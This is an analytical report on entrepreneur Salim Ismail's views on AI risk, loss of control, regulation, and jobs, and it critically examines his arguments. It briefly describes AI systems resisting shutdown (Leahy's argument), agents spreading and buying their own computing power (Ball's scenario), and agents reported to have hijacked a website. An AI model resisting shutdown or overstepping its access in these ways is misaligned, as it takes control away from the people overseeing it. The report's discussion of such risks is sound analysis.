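# Salim Ismail's views on AI risk and AI regulation

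## Who is Salim Ismail, and where has he spoken about AI risk?

Salim Ismail is a Canadian technology entrepreneur, author and speaker. He is best known for the business book *Exponential Organizations* and as the first executive director of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley programme that teaches executives and founders about fast-moving technologies. Since 2023 he has often talked about the future of artificial intelligence, mostly on podcasts and at conferences. He gives little weight to the fear of hostile machines, but he expects about ten dangerous years while public institutions fail to keep up with the technology, and he doubts that government policy can control AI.

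Ismail speaks as an entrepreneur and an adviser to companies. He is not a researcher in AI safety, the study of how AI systems fail and how to keep them under human control. He argues from business history far more than from experiments on AI models.

### Career and commercial interest

According to the podcaster Socrates (2015), in *Singularity University Global Ambassador Salim Ismail on Exponential Organizations*, Ismail had by then founded or operated seven early-stage companies. One of them, PubSub Concepts, did some of the groundwork for the real-time web. Google bought another, Angstro, in August 2010. Between the two, he was a vice president at Yahoo, where he took charge of Brickhouse, its internal product incubator, in 2007. He then helped build Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and later became the university's global ambassador.

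Ismail's views differ from what the university's name suggests. The singularity commonly means the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, and as early as 2011 Ismail explained to Socrates why he was not a "singularitarian". In Info-Tech Research Group's *The AI Comet Has Struck*, a podcast interview of April 2026, he recalled a visiting physicist who admired the programme but remarked that it was neither a university nor about the singularity. Ismail does say that the singularity has begun, but he uses the term more loosely, to mean change so fast that existing models of the world fail.

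*Exponential Organizations* grew out of the university's classes, where executives spent a week hearing about coming changes and then asked what they should do when they returned to work. Ismail and his co-authors studied 150 of the fastest-growing start-ups of the time and published their answer in 2014, with a second edition in 2023. He defines an exponential organisation as one that scales ten times better, faster or cheaper than its peers. He often uses Airbnb as an example, because adding a room costs it almost nothing, while a hotel chain has to put up a building. In the draft of a third book, *The Organizational Singularity*, Ismail argues that AI lowers the cost of coordinating work so much that a company will need far fewer people and will survive mainly as the body accountable for what its software does.

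OpenExO, the company he founded, sells help with this. Ismail told Info-Tech Research Group that it has trained 44,000 people in 150 countries, who advise companies and governments, and he likened the network to a distributed McKinsey. Much of his public output promotes something for sale. In a signed newsletter that April, Ismail (2026) moved from a photograph of the Earth to the redesign of organisations and then to an invitation to a workshop. OpenExO's *The Organizational Singularity Presentation from 24 August 2026* (2026) ends with a self-assessment and "the path into ExO Leap", one of the company's programmes. Speakers Inc's *Salim Ismail* lists his fee as $35,001 to $50,000 a talk, and AAE Speakers' *Salim Ismail* describes him as a partner in a venture fund who gives more than 150 talks a year.

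Ismail has a commercial interest in presenting disruption as close but survivable, because clients who think it is far off or hopeless won't buy help with it. He says that most organisations will not survive the next decade in their present form, and that those which rebuild themselves around AI will flourish. His commercial interest doesn't make his forecasts wrong, but his claims about speed need checking against independent figures. Remarks that weaken his sales pitch, such as his doubts about how soon humanoid robots will arrive, deserve rather more trust.

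### Straight lines and doublings

Ismail's views on both risk and regulation rest on his argument that people and institutions expect change to be linear, while the technologies that matter most improve exponentially. He calls a technology exponential if its performance for its price doubles at a regular interval, as computing's has for decades. He counts about a dozen such technologies today. He told Info-Tech Research Group that the price performance of drones doubles every nine months and that the resolution of brain imaging doubles every year.

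Ismail's standard illustration of exponential growth is a walk. Thirty steps of one metre take him to the other end of his house, and anybody can guess where he will be a third or two-thirds of the way through. If the distance instead doubles with each step, he has gone two metres after the first step, four after the second, eight after the third and about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) after the thirtieth. Ismail says this is 26 times around the Earth, though it is closer to 27. After ten steps he has gone about a kilometre. After twenty, with two-thirds of the steps taken, he has gone about 1,050 kilometres, which is only 0.1% of the total distance.

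He then gives the example of a sheet of paper a tenth of a millimetre thick, which he says would reach the Sun after 50 folds. It would actually be about 113 million kilometres thick, enough to reach roughly three-quarters of the way. His figures are often imprecise like this, but of the right order of magnitude.

A hazard that grows by doubling looks trivial for most of its life before it looks serious. Doubling also complicates lawmaking. If a legislature needs two years to pass a statute and the technology doubles in power every nine months, the technology will be about six times as powerful when the law takes effect as when drafting began. That is awkward, though a sensible drafter could allow for it.

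Ismail gives a much faster growth rate for AI. "AI today is doubling every 8 to 10 weeks," he said in the April 2026 interview, adding that it may be the fastest-moving technology ever. At that rate, AI would grow between 37-fold and 90-fold in a year. Over the same two years of drafting, it would grow between 1,300-fold and 8,000-fold, and lawmakers could not anticipate what their statute would have to regulate.

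Ismail did not say what is doubling in AI. He named price performance for drones and resolution for brain imaging, but for AI he gave only the interval. He could have meant the skill of the best models, the price of using them, the computing power behind them or the number of users. A moment later he put the doubling times of all his technologies between 6 and 30 months, a range that excludes his own figure for AI. The one figure in his draft book to compare it with is the annualised revenue of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, which he reports grew from roughly $1 billion in December 2024 to $44 billion by May 2026. That is a doubling about every three months, which is extraordinary for a company's sales but still slower than 8 to 10 weeks. Revenue is a poor measure of what the models can do, though, and nobody can test his claim without knowing what quantity he meant. The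 answer matters because lawmakers who would struggle with a technology that doubles every nine months, as he says drones do, might find one that doubles every nine weeks impossible to regulate.

A second gap is that the walk shows what doubling does if it continues for 30 steps, but gives no reason to think that any particular technology will get that far. Fast progress in a product's parts also doesn't establish when the finished product will arrive. Ismail seems to accept this when he talks about specific machines. In the same conversation, he said data centres in orbit were five to seven years away, rather than the two or three he attributed to Elon Musk, because space is "really, really hard". He also thought humanoid robots were further off than most people suppose, because of legal liability and the endless variety of unusual situations.

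### The immune system

Ismail's other main idea is the "immune system", his term for the way organisations and societies resist disruptive ideas, much as a body attacks foreign tissue. He uses it to explain why organisations react badly to fast change even when they can see it coming.

Ismail traces his idea that companies have immune systems to his time at Brickhouse, where Yahoo had hired him to come up with disruptive products. He told Info-Tech Research Group that he spent all his time fighting the company, which coped worse the more disruptive the idea was. He would have expected that of a bank or a telephone company, but not of a Silicon Valley firm that he described as less than ten years old (it was about twelve). The chief technology officer of Autodesk, a software company, eventually told him that Yahoo had an immune system problem and that anything disruptive would bring out the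 antibodies.

Ismail soon turned the metaphor into a service. In 2015 the chief information officer of Procter & Gamble called to tell him that the book was required reading there. Ismail asked for a division to test a remedy on, which led to a ten-week programme. He says his organisation has since run it about 100 times and that it reliably moves a company's leadership and culture three years ahead, but he offered no measurement of either.

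At the AI Made Real summit in Toronto in May 2026, Ismail used Marriott as an example. According to Digital Journal, he said the company had once come up with every idea that became TripAdvisor, Airbnb and Booking.com, but built none of them because its hotels were doing too well to put at risk. He said Marriott would be worth three times as much if it had spun those ideas out. He contrasted it with a Chinese used-car dealer that priced cars by running photographs and engine sounds through a machine-learning model. The dealer had no older business to protect and, by his account, took 80 per cent of the country's market in seven years.

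Ismail applies the idea to individuals as well as companies. In individuals, he traces it to the amygdala, a part of the brain that responds to threats, which he says makes people attend to bad news first. In his TEDxToronto talk, which Speakers Inc summarises, he extends the idea to society at large.

This is a persuasive account of why large companies waste good ideas, and plenty of people who have worked in one will recognise it. It is weaker as a guide to who is right. An immune system mostly fights real infections, and the Marriott story counts three ideas that turned into giants but leaves out however many bad ones the same committees stopped. Applying the metaphor to the public also makes it easy to treat an objection to AI as a reflex instead of answering it. Ismail allows for some of this in his draft book when he writes of governments, which have procurement rules and duties to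 taxpayers, "The immune system isn't a bug. It's the product." Public bodies are slow partly because people designed them to be careful with other people's money and rights.

### The record and its limits

Nearly all of Ismail's statements about AI risk are spoken. The largest share comes from *Moonshots*, the podcast of Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and co-founder of Singularity University, where Ismail has appeared regularly since 2023. His longest single statement is the nearly two-hour interview in Digital Disruption's *The AI Comet Has Struck* (2026), which is dated 6 April in its listing. He gave the Toronto keynote on 6 May, according to the schedule from KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm that held the invitation-only summit.

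Each of these sources has a weakness as evidence. *Moonshots* is a panel on which several people with similar opinions finish one another's thoughts. Ismail also switches between "I" and "we". In an April interview, he told Geoff Nielson that "we in the podcast" are clear that the singularity is under way, which makes it hard to tell his own conviction from the panel's shared view. A panel remark counts as his in this report only where it is certain that he said it.

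Nielson was the only other speaker in the April interview. His questions were friendly, and he never asked what was doubling every 8 to 10 weeks. The published transcript is also clearly software-generated. It has "Kostas Law" for Coase's law, the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist, and "joke" where Ismail must have said AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental tasks), a term he rejects as undefined. The most common error turns "AI" into "I", so Ismail appears to say "I will do things much more quickly" than humans can. Readers can correct errors like these from context, but a missing "not" would be harder to spot.

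The main source for the Toronto talk is a journalist's report in Digital Journal, which quotes only one line of Ismail's reply to a question about government policy. The conclusion that he is not optimistic is the reporter's own, though it is a natural one.

Ismail has written much less about AI risk than he has said about it. The draft of *The Organizational Singularity* comes closest to a considered statement on risk or policy, with pages on how a company should control its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and a chapter on government. Ismail is its named author "with contributors", so the ideas are safer to attribute to him than the exact phrasing. The text has also kept changing. In March, OpenExO's *Organizational Singularity Summary* (2026) called the breakthrough behind the argument "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that AI researchers generally use for AI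 building better AI. By version 24 of the draft, which cites events as late as the end of May, Ismail explained that he meant agents improving the workflows they carry out, and that his argument doesn't require any AI to redesign itself. Someone who had read only the March summary could have thought he was making a far more alarming claim.

The book cites outside support for its diagnosis, including a KPMG index that Ismail says reached the same conclusion "from the outside". This overstates KPMG's independence, since the firm had already given him the opening keynote at a symposium in Utah and afterwards passed on to its guests his advice to innovate at the edge of the organisation or face the "immune system" (KPMG, 2024).

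The draft explains how to read its claims. The frameworks are prescriptions. The observable claims are meant as facts and come from named studies. The forecasts are "directional", and Ismail expects their specific numbers to be wrong. He doesn't label his claims this way in his talks, and he stated the figure of 8 to 10 weeks as a current fact without citing a study.

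## What does he say to the fear that advanced AI will escape human control?

The fear is that a capable AI system will pursue aims its makers never intended and that nobody will be able to stop it. In September 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described one version of this in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He imagines AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, until they resemble "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". He called a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

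Ismail has responded to this fear in several ways over the years. He says that AGI is too vague a term to base a forecast on, and that the fear comes from an old part of the brain and from movies. He has also argued that more conscious beings do less harm. A podcast he co-hosted included the argument that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have no reason to prey on people, but that argument may not be his.

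### Does the term AGI mean anything?

Ismail argued against the term AGI in February 2024, on episode 84 of *Moonshots*. According to *AI Deep Fakes, AGI, Sam Altman & the Latest in Tech*, a summary of the episode by an outside company, Ray Data Co, he objected that nobody can define intelligence and nobody knows what it would mean for a machine to overtake ours. He added that an IQ test measures only two of about twelve facets of intelligence. When Nielson interviewed him in April 2026, Ismail counted 14 definitions of AGI.

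This is a good objection to forecasts. The same episode covered a chart from ARK Invest, an investment firm, in which the predicted wait for AGI fell from 50 years in 2020 to 34 in 2021, 18 in 2022 and 8 in 2023. Better models probably explain much of that fall. But if forecasters were also loosening their definition of AGI, the chart combines that change with progress in AI, and nobody can separate the two.

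The confusion over what "AGI" means had not eased by September 2026. The episode list that includes Moonshots' *Frontier Labs Want to Slow Down, OpenAI Delays Its 2026 IPO* (2026) shows that on 1 September the panel discussed a four-month AGI timeline from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A week later it discussed a declaration by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AGI had already arrived. The two men could have disagreed only about the definition.

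The objection is a much weaker reply to the fear of losing control, because a system can do harm whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Ball's scenario requires software that can earn money, pay for servers and spread across a network. Engineers can test for each of those abilities without settling whether the software is intelligent.

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, made a similar point on the February 2025 panel with Ismail. According to Ray Data Co's *AGI Is Here You Just Don't Realize It Yet* (2025), Gawdat held that AGI had in effect arrived and that quibbling over definitions missed the point. He cited the scores of OpenAI's o3 model on the ARC-AGI test and a doubling of AI capability about every six months. Ismail was more cautious about timing and expected mainstream transformation to take ten years, because use lags behind capability, as it has with self-driving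 cars. He may well be right, and slow adoption would give companies and workers time to adjust, but it offers less protection against losing control of AI, which could begin with one system in one laboratory.

The lack of a definition also weakens reassurances about AGI, because someone who can't say what AGI is can't say that it is far away or promise to recognise it when it arrives. Ismail has a sound case for dropping the word and naming the abilities that worry people, but doing so wouldn't make those abilities any less worrying.

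### The amygdala and the movies

The amygdala is also Ismail's main explanation for the fear of AI. He told Info-Tech Research Group that 10,000 years ago, missing good news might mean going without some fruit, but missing bad news meant death. He said people are therefore ten times more likely to pay attention to bad news, but gave no source for the number. In his account, Hollywood preys on this reflex. He named *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* and summed up the usual plot: "If we're lucky, we're pets. And if we're unlucky, we're food". He said that if he could wave a wand, he would cut out everyone's amygdala.

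His best example is the self-driving car. People imagine one killing somebody and want to ban them until they are safe, yet they tolerate the deaths that drunk drivers cause now. Fear can distort judgement here, and safety researchers can show that it has by counting crashes involving self-driving cars and crashes involving drunk drivers.

Survey figures read out on his own podcast that month also seem to support him. In the 17 April episode of Moonshots (2026), Diamandis cited Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found that 73% of experts were optimistic about AI, against 23% of the public. If the people who know most about AI fear it least, unfamiliarity is a plausible cause of the fear, though an expert can be optimistic about AI in general and still see a small chance of disaster. But a panellist then pointed out that 80% of people in China are optimistic about AI, and attributed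 the difference to "something in the system" rather than human nature. The amygdala alone can't explain that gap, since people in China have the same brain anatomy.

Even a correct account of where a fear comes from wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. People who often raise false alarms can still be right about a real danger, and the only way to find out is to check the evidence.

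Ismail's story about the bushes is a good defence of nervousness. Running from a harmless noise meant losing a little fruit, but ignoring a lion meant death, so running was the right policy even if most noises were harmless. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at a few per cent and want precautions are reasoning in the same way. Ismail's answer is that the reflex is obsolete because the chance of a lion jumping out is now almost zero. He is right about lions, but the dispute is over whether advanced AI poses a comparable danger, and the history of the amygdala has no bearing on that.

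The best-known warnings did not come from film-makers either. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 blog post that Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes. He argued from evolution that a species that is no longer the fittest may disappear. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) prints in full. The statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it. AI executives might benefit when their product sounds powerful enough to end the world, which would be a reason to check their arguments, but a commercial motive is different from a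 fear response in the amygdala.

Ismail admits to a bias. "I could be wrong because I've got rose colored glasses on," he said in the April interview, while predicting that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. He defended that forecast by saying that every earlier wave of technology had done the same. He can cite a long record on jobs, but there is none for living with machines more intelligent than their makers.

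### Guidance instead of containment

In March 2024, on episode 94 of *Moonshots*, Diamandis and Ismail played and commented on clips from the Abundance Summit, a conference Diamandis co-founded. Ray Data Co's *Leading Experts Predictions on the Future of AI & AGI* summarises their discussion of containment. According to the summary, there were two absolute barriers against dangerous AI, which were to keep it off the web and not let it write its own code. Developers broke both almost at once, so guidance is the only option left. It is unclear from the summary which of the two men argued this. Ismail is the one reported as arguing next that more conscious beings do less harm, so the way to make AI safe is to make it as conscious as possible, as fast as possible.

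Some of the people most worried about AI would accept the claim about containment. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, made a similar case on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*. He first gave a theoretical argument that a system pursuing a goal has an incentive to stop people from switching it off, because it would fail at the goal if they did. He thought a better argument was that nobody will switch these systems off, because companies' share prices depend on deploying them widely, millions of people use them, and hobbyists run open versions on their own machines. His host added that if 90% of companies built in an off switch, the other 10% might not. Leahy finds all this alarming, while on *Moonshots* much the same observation was a reason to move on to guidance.

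But "impossible" is too strong a word for what happened to the two barriers. Developers connected their models to the web because that made them more useful and helped them sell, and a company can reverse a commercial decision. The *Moonshots* listings for 2026 have evidence on both sides. In August the panel discussed OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models, so a leading developer can stop when it wants to. In September it discussed OpenAI agents that had hijacked a German website.

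Guidance could mean several things. In one of the summit clips, Elon Musk said that developers should raise an AI like a child, teach it to be as truthful as possible and never force it to lie. Gawdat had used a similar comparison in June 2023. In his version, given in Ray Data Co's *AI Expert's Urgent Wake-Up Call* (2023), AI learns its values from human behaviour, as the young Superman learned his from the Kent family. Both approaches work only if the AI keeps the values it is taught. Safety researchers are trying to find out whether it does and how to tell.

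Ismail's version is harder to defend because it depends on consciousness. Humans are presumably among the most conscious animals, yet they fight the wars he lists when he describes how badly the world is going. Ray Data Co's note on the episode calls his thesis "interesting but unfalsifiable". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, says in Thought Economics' *AI Safety*, "We don't have a way to test for consciousness". Ismail himself remarked in 2026 that consciousness has neither a definition nor a test. In February 2024 he dismissed AGI as undefined, yet a month later he based his case for AI's safety on another undefined term.

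He may have meant something more modest, for instance that beings more aware of other creatures' feelings treat them better. That is more plausible, but it is now a claim about values, and it faces a well-known objection. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A chess program can improve until no human can beat it and still have no goal beyond chess.

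Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, so it does not outright refute a claim about consciousness. Ismail could reply that consciousness brings concern for others even if intelligence doesn't. He would then need evidence for that link, and developers would need a way to build consciousness and check that they had succeeded. Without such a check, "as fast as possible" is dangerous advice, because a company that had built a very capable machine with no concern for anyone couldn't tell that it had.

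Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist on the *Moonshots* panel, offered guidance in the April 2026 episode that, unlike the consciousness thesis, can be tested. He described a new Anthropic paper in which a weaker model supervised the alignment of a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising machines smarter than they are. He said it worked, and he took this as a sign that people could control superintelligences. One success with models that researchers can still check is weak evidence for that conclusion.

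Ismail sounded less confident in that episode than he had two years earlier. When Diamandis asked him about the AI Index, he said that leaders now had to govern systems they barely understood and could not do without.

### Would a superintelligence have any reason to harm people?

Ray Data Co's summary of episode 94 includes another argument, that an AI a billion times smarter than humans would treat people as people treat their pets, helping them along instead of consuming them. On this view, Hollywood's scenarios assume scarcity when the universe is abundant.

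This argument is unattributed in the summary and could as easily be Diamandis's as Ismail's. It resembles what Ismail told Info-Tech Research Group in 2026, that he expects nations to fight far less once energy is almost free. But in the same interview he made fun of films in which humans end up as pets, and in this argument that is a good outcome.

The argument has some merit, whoever made it. Animals prey on one another because they need food. A machine that could use all the Sun's output and the asteroids' metals would gain very little by taking what humans have, since the Earth has only a tiny share of either.

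The usual fear, however, is that an AI could have a reason to act against people without hunger or malice. Leahy argues that people are a danger to the machine because they can switch it off, however much energy there is elsewhere. Abundance in the universe also doesn't help a system trying to get more computing power next year. People and machines already compete for the same power grid. Diamandis quoted a figure in the April 2026 episode of Moonshots that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data centres in a single quarter of 2025, with electricity and water among the main complaints. Ismail is not sure that abundance would bring peace even among humans, and said of war in a world of free energy, "I'm sure we'll find reasons."

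The comparison with pets might comfort someone who fears extinction, but it still describes a loss of control, because a dog has no say in where it lives, whether it breeds or when its owner has it put down. Gawdat openly accepts this. In the February 2025 discussion he predicted that things would improve once AI had real authority to make decisions and its logic overrode people's competitive instincts. Ray Data Co describes Ismail as broadly agreeing with Gawdat's thesis, but doesn't record his view on giving AI that authority.

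### Pause campaigners and the odds of disaster

In March 2023, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to developing more powerful AI. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, names Musk among the signatories. A year later, *Moonshots* played Musk's advice on raising AI like a child. Ismail does not seem to have commented publicly on the letter.

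He did comment on the violence of April 2026. On 10 April a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, and three days later a gunman fired shots at Altman's property there. Diamandis said on *Moonshots* that the first suspect had been on the member list of a pause group's online forum, and that Altman had nonetheless called the fear of AI justified. Ismail replied that a technology that feels "uncontrollable and unequally distributed" will provoke this kind of backlash. "Everybody loses," he said, including the attacker, and he urged people of all political views to look for an outcome in which both sides win.

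That reply is milder and more convincing than his talk of amygdalas. In it, he attributes the anger to the technology's features and how companies are distributing it, which people could address.

Wissner-Gross made the harsh remarks about pause campaigners in that episode. He said the pause movement should itself be paused, or perhaps "deleted", and then called the violence completely unacceptable. In his view, the 2023 letter only made the industry move faster, because any company or country that stops will fall behind its rivals and then have to catch up.

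A later speaker, probably Ismail, compared a pause to President George W. Bush's "ban" on stem cell research, which he said had moved the work abroad and dropped the United States from first place to eighth. (Bush restricted federal funding for the research but did not ban it.) He also said that every exponential breakthrough produces both believers and "immune system responses". The transcript has no speaker labels, but this is Ismail's vocabulary.

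His fellow panellists and guests differ widely on the odds of disaster. Musk put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20% in the clip from the 2024 summit. Shapira says in *Emad Mostaque has a 50% P(Doom)* that Mostaque, who co-founded the AI company Stability AI and often appears on *Moonshots*, puts it at 50%. Ismail told Nielson that he tends to be more optimistic than Gawdat, though, like Gawdat, he expects a dangerous decade first.

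Since then the demand to slow down has spread to the AI companies. The signatories listed in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. They want the ability to pace development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, endorsed the letter and said that its research on AI that improves itself pointed to the same need. These people work with the strongest models every day, so unfamiliarity can't explain their concern.

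Their request also partly answers Wissner-Gross's objection. He is right that a company that stops alone may lose its place, but senior people at two rival companies are asking for the means to slow down. They still have no answer for competitors abroad. In remarks Axios reported that September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

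## Which dangers from AI does he take seriously?

The danger Ismail accepts is that societies could break down during the transition to abundance. He expects AI and cheap energy to bring about this condition, in which energy, goods and services are so cheap that scarcity no longer organises the economy. Asked in April 2026 about the "messy decade" that Mo Gawdat predicts, Ismail told Info-Tech Research Group that he totally agreed and that about ten very dangerous years lie ahead. He expects progress to "go vertical" afterwards if people handle those years well, and "several hundred years of the Dark Ages" if they don't.

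Ismail illustrated the decade with the hype cycle, a curve from the research firm Gartner. Expectations of a new technology shoot up, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and slowly recover. He says that civilisation as a whole is now on this curve and that his work is to keep the trough shallow and short. The comparison understates his own fear. Gartner's curve tracks enthusiasm for a product, and when 3D printing fell into the trough, people merely stopped talking about it. The curve also ends in a recovery, which nobody can assume if a dark age is possible.

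### Fifty institutions

Ismail counts about 50 institutions "by which we run the world", including legal systems, health care, intellectual property and government. He says all of them are dissolving as a dozen technologies advance and combine. He says 20 "Gutenberg problems", each as disruptive as the printing press, are arriving together. He also likes the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity has Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology, and he blames the gaps between the three for all our problems.

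Public institutions worry him far more than companies do. A company that fails to adapt goes out of business and a rival serves its customers, but people have nowhere else to go if a court or ministry stops working.

Democracy is his fullest example. He argued that voters need time to take in an issue and the pace of change doesn't allow it, so countries turn to leaders who can decide quickly, and then depend on one person's whims. He named Jair Bolsonaro and Donald Trump. A few minutes later he attributed their rise instead to frightening news coverage and the amygdala. Both explanations may be right, but he offered evidence for neither. Both men first won the presidency years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so generative AI can't explain those victories. Brazil's institutions have not dissolved, since voters removed Bolsonaro in 2022 and the Supreme Court convicted him in 2025 of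 plotting a coup.

Ismail is more convincing on education. He says universities mostly teach students the skills for a particular profession, such as accountancy or law, which graduates then sell to employers. A student starting a four-year degree is betting on what employers will want at the end of it, and AI makes that a much worse bet. He expects a "massive collapse" in education as a result. Anyone can check that prediction against enrolment and graduates' pay.

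Ismail also worries about what technology does to children. He told Nielson that tablets in classrooms are "ruining the kids", who need to learn by moving about and handling things, and that nobody should have a device before the age of 16 to 18. He doubts AI partners too, because he thinks that people work out their deepest problems in long relationships and that an AI gives them no chance to do so. Here he wants to hold a technology back until it is safe for its users, though he criticises other people for wanting the same with self-driving cars.

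### Star Trek and Mad Max

Ismail calls the good outcome a "Star Trek" future and the bad one a "Mad Max" future, after the film series set in a violent wasteland. His examples are Silicon Valley and Shenzhen, where a drone might deliver his coffee, for the first, and Gaza and Ukraine for the second. He used to think the world would get one or the other and that the task was to steer it toward the good one, but he now thinks it is getting both at once. The subtitle of *The Dozen Doublings* (Tamati, 2026), a blog post about the interview, still presented the two futures as a choice, the view Ismail said he had given up.

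The change matters more than Ismail acknowledged. Everybody can hope to reach abundance if the whole world goes through one bad decade first, but if both futures exist side by side, some places may reach it while others stay poor and violent for much longer, and global averages would hide the difference. He didn't say how anyone would get from the bad future to the good one, beyond hoping that abundant energy within two to four years will leave countries with less to fight over. He claimed in the interview that all of today's wars are about oil. That is hard to reconcile with his own examples, Gaza and Ukraine, where the fighting is mainly over territory, security and national identity.

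### How far he agrees with Gawdat

Gawdat's own timetable has changed. He expected five to seven years of dystopia before abundance, according to *Moonshots EP 153* (2025), Ray Data Co's unsigned notes on the panel the two men joined that February. By August, in an interview transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), he expected 12 to 15 years of dystopia, which he thought was unavoidable and said had already begun. He gave Nielson a similar figure that year in Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*.

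He may have become gloomier in those six months, or the earlier figure in the notes may be wrong. The notes are a summary, not a transcript, and at least one other detail in them is doubtful. They expand "FACE RIPS", Gawdat's acronym for the coming disruptions, as finance, autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and so on, but Gawdat gave the letters different meanings in August.

Ismail's ten years in the notes was an estimate of how long AI would take to transform everyday life, so it can't be compared with Gawdat's five to seven. In April 2026 he also gave ten years as the length of the dangerous period, which would end in about 2036. Gawdat's August estimate ends between 2037 and 2040. Ismail calls himself an optimist and Gawdat less optimistic, but their dates are only a few years apart. Ismail thinks people can still avoid the worst of it, whereas Gawdat has called the dystopia unavoidable.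 Gawdat still sees a role for governments, though. Metacast's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), a summary of an interview from June, says he predicts job disruption and possible civil unrest by 2027 if they fail to prepare.

Gawdat and Ismail also differ on the source of the danger. Gawdat sees intelligence as neither good nor bad, and worries about the values people hold when AI arrives, including their willingness to do whatever is legal even if it is wrong. Ismail talks mainly about institutions. On the panel, he borrowed Lawrence Bloom's comparison of capitalism and fossil fuels to a booster rocket, which is needed for lift-off but too heavy to keep. The comparison suits his fear because a rocket that drops its first stage will crash if the second fails to fire.

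According to *Moonshots EP 153*, both men thought the greatest danger was the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. Faster adoption could narrow that gap, and Ismail's company helps clients adopt AI faster. But faster adoption also gives workers less time to find other work, so his case depends heavily on what happens to jobs.

### Would there be enough jobs?

Ismail does not expect mass unemployment. He thinks AI agents will do most knowledge work while people supervise them and handle the exceptions, so a typical company will need only 20 to 30% of its current staff. He says the rest won't be out of work "because we'll create five times more companies".

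The arithmetic only just works. Suppose each new firm is the same size as the shrunken old ones. To keep total employment steady, there would need to be 3.3 times as many firms if each existing firm keeps 30% of its staff, and five times as many if each keeps 20%. With five times as many firms, employment would end up between its present level and 50% above it.

Later in the interview, however, Ismail predicted billion-dollar companies of 5 to 10 people, and with companies that small, having five times as many would not keep everyone employed. If a firm of 1,000 people keeps 250 and four new firms employ ten people each, the five firms together employ 290, and 71% of the jobs are gone. Finding work for the 750 people who lost their jobs would take 75 new firms of that size.

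The new firms would also need customers. A firm that cuts its staff because AI does the work presumably still produces as much as before, so five times as many firms would produce about five times as much. Over his ten years, that means growth of about 17% a year, and even the lower figure of 3.3 times means about 13%. Both rates are higher than the roughly 10% a year China managed in its best decade.

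Ismail's answer is the Jevons paradox, the observation that total consumption of a resource often rises when people use it more efficiently. He told Nielson he had worried that GDP would collapse once robots did all the work, but had changed his mind over the previous six months. He gave the example of driving his son to school, which nobody counts as economic activity, whereas a robotaxi ride would be a sale. He is right that the sale would add to GDP, but it wouldn't give anybody a driving job.

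### Cash machines and robots

Ismail's main evidence is history. He says that automation has produced more work "100 times out of 100", and he gave two examples.

In the first, banks introduced cash machines in the 1970s and people feared for the tellers. The cost of running a branch then fell about tenfold, banks opened ten times as many branches, and the number of tellers didn't change. The economist James Bessen did much to make this story famous, but his figures are far smaller. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), he reported that the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Multiplying the two changes (0.65 × 1.43) gives 93% of the original number of tellers. So Ismail is right that new branches made up for most of the lost teller jobs, but the number of branches grew by far less than he says.

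Ismail also leaves out the later fall in teller jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 560,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks and made branches cheaper to run, but online and mobile banking let customers do without the branch. He expects AI agents to run whole workflows, which sounds much more like mobile banking than a cash machine.

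As a second example, he says South Korea, Sweden and Germany have the most robots and the lowest unemployment in the world. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, ranked South Korea first in 2023, with 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, Germany fourth with 429 and Sweden sixth with 347. Official unemployment in 2024 was low in South Korea (about 2.8%) and Germany (about 3.4%), but Sweden's rate of about 8.4% was one of the highest in the European Union.

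Robots may not explain either Sweden's unemployment or South Korea's low rate. A country with an ageing population and few spare workers has good reason to buy robots, so low unemployment could cause automation rather than result from it. The comparison does show that a country can have many robots and plenty of jobs, but not that this will happen everywhere, or that software that can do office work will have the same effect as a welding robot.

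Ismail said "the evidence is not there" for the pessimists' case. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that AI will cause mass unemployment, but neither of his examples shows that it won't. He twice reminded Nielson of his own rose-coloured glasses and called himself "a bit of a radical optimist".

### Universal basic income

Despite his confidence about jobs, Ismail supports a universal basic income, a regular government payment to every citizen whether or not they work. He told Info-Tech Research Group that "we're huge fans" of the idea, and he thinks governments will eventually have no choice but to move to it. But he has "very little confidence" that the public sector can get there, because the leap from a system of taxes, employment and labour unions is so large.

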